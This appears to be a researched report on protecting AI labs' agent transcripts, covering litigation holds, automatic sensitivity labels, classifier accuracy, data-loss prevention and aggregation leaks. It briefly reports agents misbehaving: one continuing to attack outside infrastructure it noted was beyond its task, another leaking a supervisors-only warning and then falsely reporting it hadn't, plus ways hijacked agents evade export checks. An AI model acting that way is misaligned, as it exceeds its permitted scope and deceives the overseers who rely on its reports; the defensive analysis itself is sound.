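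Apart from the risk of spying, a company may want to delete its agents' logs because they could be used against it in a lawsuit. The law firm Steptoe explains that the American rule on what each side must hand over covers data in any medium, so agents' notes are evidence like any other document. Lawyers usually have to infer what a company knew or intended from emails and drafts, but agents write their reasons down. One of OpenAI's agents noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its task, then continued because other agents were doing it.

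A company has to stop deleting relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, an obligation lawyers call a litigation hold. If it loses electronic evidence that nobody can replace, a federal judge can order measures to remedy the harm. If it destroyed the evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable, or even decide the case against the company.

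Courts can also override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, usually within 30 days. The requirement to save new output ended that September.

A broad legal hold can undo most of the security benefit of early deletion. If a hold covered all of a laboratory's transcripts for a year, a four-week archive would grow to 56 weeks, and its live value would rise from 10% to 78% of a permanent archive's. Most holds cover only records relevant to the dispute, so a company that can tell which project each transcript belongs to could keep the relevant ones and continue deleting the rest. Automatic labels would make this much easier.

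## Labelling machine-written research and blocking its export

Labels that identify the transcripts relevant to a lawsuit could also control who may open each one and whether it may leave the network. A leading company's agents write too many transcripts for people to label, so software would have to label nearly all of them. Its mistakes would leave some secrets unprotected and keep researchers from using some ordinary records.

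### From a new file to a blocked transfer

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to summarise last week's optimiser experiments. The agent reads a public paper and the experiment logs, which the company has marked as restricted. The software that runs the agent keeps a list of the files the agent opened. When the agent saves its summary, the software labels it based on that list, the summary's text or the project's name.

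The storage system then encrypts the summary with the project's key, and the search tool hides it from people and agents on other projects. If an agent tries to send the summary to an outside service, an export check blocks the transfer or requires a person's approval. The check is a form of data-loss prevention, software that inspects outgoing data and blocks transfers that violate policy.

In the RAND study, formal labels and data-loss prevention both start at level 3, which is meant to stop insiders and criminal groups. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest labels such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", depending on how much harm disclosure would do. The operating system can then stop programs from copying a marked file to an unapproved folder or an outside cloud account. At level 4, the core of the operating system marks every copy, export and intermediate file made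 from a sensitive one. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) relies less on inspection, because it prohibits external network connections.

Automatic labelling still seems to be rare. IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work* reports that, of 175 Australian government agencies surveyed, 87% used AI but only 8% used it to create metadata, the descriptive information that would include a label.

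### Three sources for a label

| Source | How it works | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A new file gets the strictest label of anything the agent read | Follows a secret through summaries and rewrites | Soon marks harmless files as secret |
| Content | A classifier reads the text | Can separate harmless files from sensitive ones in the same project | Misses insights unlike those it has seen |
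| Project | A supervisor labels the project, and all its files get that label | Protects insights that nobody has recognised yet | Wrong when a routine project makes a discovery |

Project labels take the least work, since a company with 1,500 projects needs only 1,500 decisions. But they make everything in a secret project secret, including the agent's notes on how to install public software. And if an agent on an unrestricted project finds a better training method, its transcripts stay unprotected until someone notices the discovery and relabels them. By then, other agents may already have copied the result into their own files.

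### How inheritance marks everything secret

*APPA* (2026), a security system for agents, treats a label partly as a list of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one file, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. If the summary also covers a third file that only Ana and Dev may read, nobody may read it.

In *SPA* (2026), a similar system, processing a record can never make it less confidential. Otherwise, anyone could remove a label by asking a model to rewrite the file. The rule has to be strict because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains, no one has solved how to trace labels through a language model. Software can't reliably identify which inputs affected the output, so it has to treat all of them as if they did.

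The share of secret files can then grow very quickly. If 1% of a company's files are secret and agents write each new file after reading ten random files from the previous generation, the share rises to 9.6% (1 − 0.99^10) in the first new generation, 63% in the second and more than 99.99% in the third. Real agents mostly read files from their own project, which slows the spread between projects but not within one.

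In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem for groups of agents. Each task had 20 steps, some of which brought in sensitive data, and any agent that received such data was restricted from then on. With five agents and four sensitive steps, the share of steps that were restricted was about five percentage points higher when all messages passed through a central coordinator than under the ideal arrangement.

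Direct links between agents reduced the problem, as did giving the sensitive steps to a few specialised agents. Using more agents also helped, but the company would have to monitor more links. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, while 20 have 190. No arrangement stopped the labels from spreading, and Gregory and colleagues concluded that companies also need a safe way to lower them. They didn't run any language models, so the effects may differ in size in a real laboratory.

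One way to lower a label is to repeat the work with fewer inputs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a method that finds which messages influenced a model's answer and generates the answer again from those alone. If the public paper was enough to answer the question, the new answer doesn't need the logs' label. This takes extra computing time, and it can't help with a summary of restricted experiments.

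### How well classifiers recognise sensitive text

A classifier avoids the spread of labels by judging each file separately, but its test scores can be misleading. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on US diplomatic cables that officials had already marked as sensitive or not. A simple classifier was right 99% of the time on the original text, but many cables still contained markings such as "(S)" for secret. When the researchers removed these markings, accuracy fell to 86%. The best model, BERT, reached 89% and caught 86.7% of the sensitive cables.

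A company's classifier could take a similar shortcut by learning the names of its secret projects. It would score well in tests on old projects but fail on a new one. It could also miss an insight that resembles none of the old secrets. For example, a note about skipping some data to rescue an unstable training run might have looked like routine maintenance before anyone knew that this could work.

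Language models can judge text without training on labelled examples, but they make many mistakes. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) had models look for sentences in Clinton White House records that US law lets the government withhold because they reveal internal deliberations. The best version of a small model that runs on local hardware found 80% of these sentences, and 54% of its flags were correct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well. Having several copies of the small model check each other raised the share of correct flags to 77%, but lowered the share of sentences found to 40%.

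The US government has had more success with a narrower task. The State Department trained a model on past decisions about which old cables it could declassify. According to the department's own figures in *AI Pilot Results* (2024), the model had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024 and reduced the number that people had to read by 80%. People still handled the cables the model classified with low confidence, checked its quality and watched for new topics. Federal News Network reported that a department official said at an event in October that the model was 97% as accurate as human reviewers and that some of the remaining errors came from faulty data.

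The American Historical Association points out that cables were ideal for such a test because they were digital from the start and the department had years of reviewed examples. An AI company's transcripts are digital too, but the company has no comparable set of past decisions, and its research topics change much faster. Reviewing other government secrets has proved harder to automate. PIDB (2024), an advisory board on declassification, published a presentation on US defence records that concluded some exemptions "will always require human review" because reviewers need the context.

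Speed is less of a problem. UKRI's *AI for accountability* reports that a British system can review more than 11 million records in one cycle, while a person manages about 200,000 a year. A company with 75 million transcripts a week would need 19,500 reviewers working at the human rate.

Even developing a classifier can put secrets at risk, because its builders need examples of sensitive text. A British government team couldn't safely test email tools on real messages, so it built a generator of synthetic ones (Data in Government, *How we used AI to help government manage its email backlog*, 2026). An AI company could do the same, but artificial secrets are likely to resemble those the company already knows about.

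### One sensitive transcript in a thousand

Anthropic's agents produce an estimated 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Suppose a company produces 75 million a week and 0.1% of them, or 75,000, are sensitive. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would be better than any of the models above, but more than 90% of the transcripts it flagged would still not be sensitive.

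The table compares it with two of the tested models. Their false-alarm rates, about 8% and 27%, follow from the published scores.

| Classifier | Correct flags | False flags | Misses | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 71,000 | 749,000 | 3,750 | 8.7% |
| BERT on cables | 65,000 | 6 million | 10,000 | 1.1% |
| Small local model on White House sentences | 60,000 | 20 million | 15,000 | 0.3% |

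The same model looks much better in the BERT test because about half of the cables in that test were sensitive. Its error rates on research transcripts would be different, and a company could reduce false alarms by accepting more misses. Accuracy alone is a poor measure here, since a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

If a person spent five minutes on each flag from the assumed classifier, the company would need about 1,700 full-time reviewers. A second classifier could recheck the flagged transcripts before people reviewed them. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first classifier's, only about 7,500 false flags would remain, but misses would rise to 7,300. Two classifiers that learned from the same examples would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

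The company could also cut most of the review work by having people check only transfers out of its network. If one transcript in a thousand leaves, and these are as likely to be sensitive as the rest, reviewers would get about 820 flags a week, which two people could handle. But this protects only the exits the company knows about, and an intruder may use a different one.

### Why exact matching fails

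Many data-loss prevention tools look for known text or patterns. This works well for passwords and access keys, which have recognisable formats, but poorly for ideas, which can be reworded. For example, "Go back to an earlier checkpoint and skip the batches before the spike" and "Rewind the run and drop the data that preceded the jump" give the same instruction, but share only the words "and" and "the". An agent rewords a file when it summarises it, so a secret can get past these tools without anyone trying to hide it.

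Software that compares meanings would catch the second sentence, but it might also block a discussion of the public PaLM paper. An attacker can also encode the text or release it a little at a time, so *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) argues against checking each message alone. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) notes that a hijacked agent may send data through an encrypted connection it normally uses. In that case, it is better to check whether the agent had any reason to read the file or contact the service.

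Agents also leak information when nobody attacks them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. Three agents did 12 ordinary office tasks, such as handling refunds and welcoming new employees. Only 15% to 58% of the runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent and the test set-up. In one run, an agent recognised that a warning about a customer was for supervisors only, told the customer about it anyway, and then reported that it hadn't. A company therefore can't rely on agents to obey labels, and needs separate software to enforce them.

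### Harmless pieces that reveal a secret together

Even a correct label on every file doesn't solve the aggregation problem, in which several harmless pieces of information together reveal a secret. One note might record that run 14 used a new optimiser, another that run 14 finished 20% sooner, and a third that the team has ordered chips for a much larger run. A rival who read all three would learn which method works and that the company is investing heavily in it.

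*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in agents' web searches. Most of its 1,001 tasks required an agent to combine private company documents with public web pages. Another model, acting as a spy, saw only the agent's searches and tried to infer private facts from them. In one example, the agent searched twice for a grocery chain's online traffic growth in 2020, then searched for something else involving the figure 15%. The spy could infer that traffic had grown by 15%, although no single search revealed this.

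The researchers then trained the agent, a small open model, in two ways. One rewarded only success at the task, while the other also penalised searches that revealed private facts, either alone or combined with earlier searches.

| Version of the agent | Tasks fully solved | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained for success only | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained for success and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
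| The same, with names removed from its searches | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Training for success alone made leaks worse, partly because the agent searched more. Telling the untrained agent to be careful lowered the leak rate only to 25.5%. The privacy training reduced leaks much more and hardly reduced success. The agent still searched more often than before training, but it named the company in 17% of its searches instead of 43%.

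These rates depend on which model plays the spy. When a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, played the spy on 100 of the tasks, it found leaks in 14.3% of the privacy-trained agent's runs, compared with 7.3% for the original spy. The documents described only three companies, and the spy saw every search in order, which a real observer might not. The private facts were also simpler than a training method.

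An export check can look for combinations within one agent's session, but not across a whole archive, because 75 million transcripts form about 2.8 quadrillion pairs. A company can instead label whole collections. For example, staff might be allowed to open any one project summary but need approval to download all 1,500.

### Encrypting records while agents use them

Ordinary encryption protects a stored transcript, but an agent or monitor has to decrypt it to read it, and an intruder who controls the computer could copy the text then. Confidential computing protects against this with hardware that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the cloud company's staff. The hardware can also prove which program is running. A company could keep its archive encrypted and release the keys only when the hardware proves that the program requesting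 them is an approved search tool or monitor.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) found that parts of this technology are ready for use, but no established system protects an agent's work from end to end. Storage and external tools are often outside the protected hardware. The hardware also doesn't stop an approved agent from reading a secret and sending it to the wrong place, so the company would still need labels and export checks. Computing directly on encrypted data gives stronger guarantees, but requires 100 to 10,000 times more computation.

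### The cost to researchers, and the help to thieves

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect "noticeable constraints" on how people work from level 3 onwards. Staff can't use their own devices for research, plug in USB drives or freely copy text between programs. For agents, much of the burden would be waiting. An agent that waits half an hour for permission to read a file could have run ten three-minute experiments in that time.

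Labels can also help a thief choose what to steal. The assumed classifier flags only 1.1% of the transcripts, but these include 95% of the sensitive ones. Most of the flags are wrong, but a thief with the list of labels could still ignore the other 99% of the transcripts. The RAND study recommends code names that reveal nothing about a project, and advises companies to protect the list that explains them. The company could store the labels apart from the files for the same reason.

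### Files and memories

Despite these faults, a company has far more control over a file than over what an employee knows. RAND's measures at level 4 include copies that expire, separate keys for each group of secrets, and hidden marks that show whose copy leaked, none of which works on a person's memory. The nearest equivalent for people comes at level 5, which bars them from working on two of the most secret areas at once and, where appropriate, imposes a waiting period when they move.

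An agent doesn't need a waiting period, because the company can end its session and start another with an empty context window and only the files that its labels allow. This stops working if the company trains its models on restricted transcripts, since the labels on those files don't carry over to know-how stored in a model's weights. RAND therefore advises, as early as level 2, keeping such models within the same security boundary as the material they were trained on.

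The people who supervise the agents still have to read some of the restricted files. Labels can reduce how many people read them, and access records can show who did, but a supervisor who has read a one-page summary can repeat it to a rival years after the company has deleted the file.
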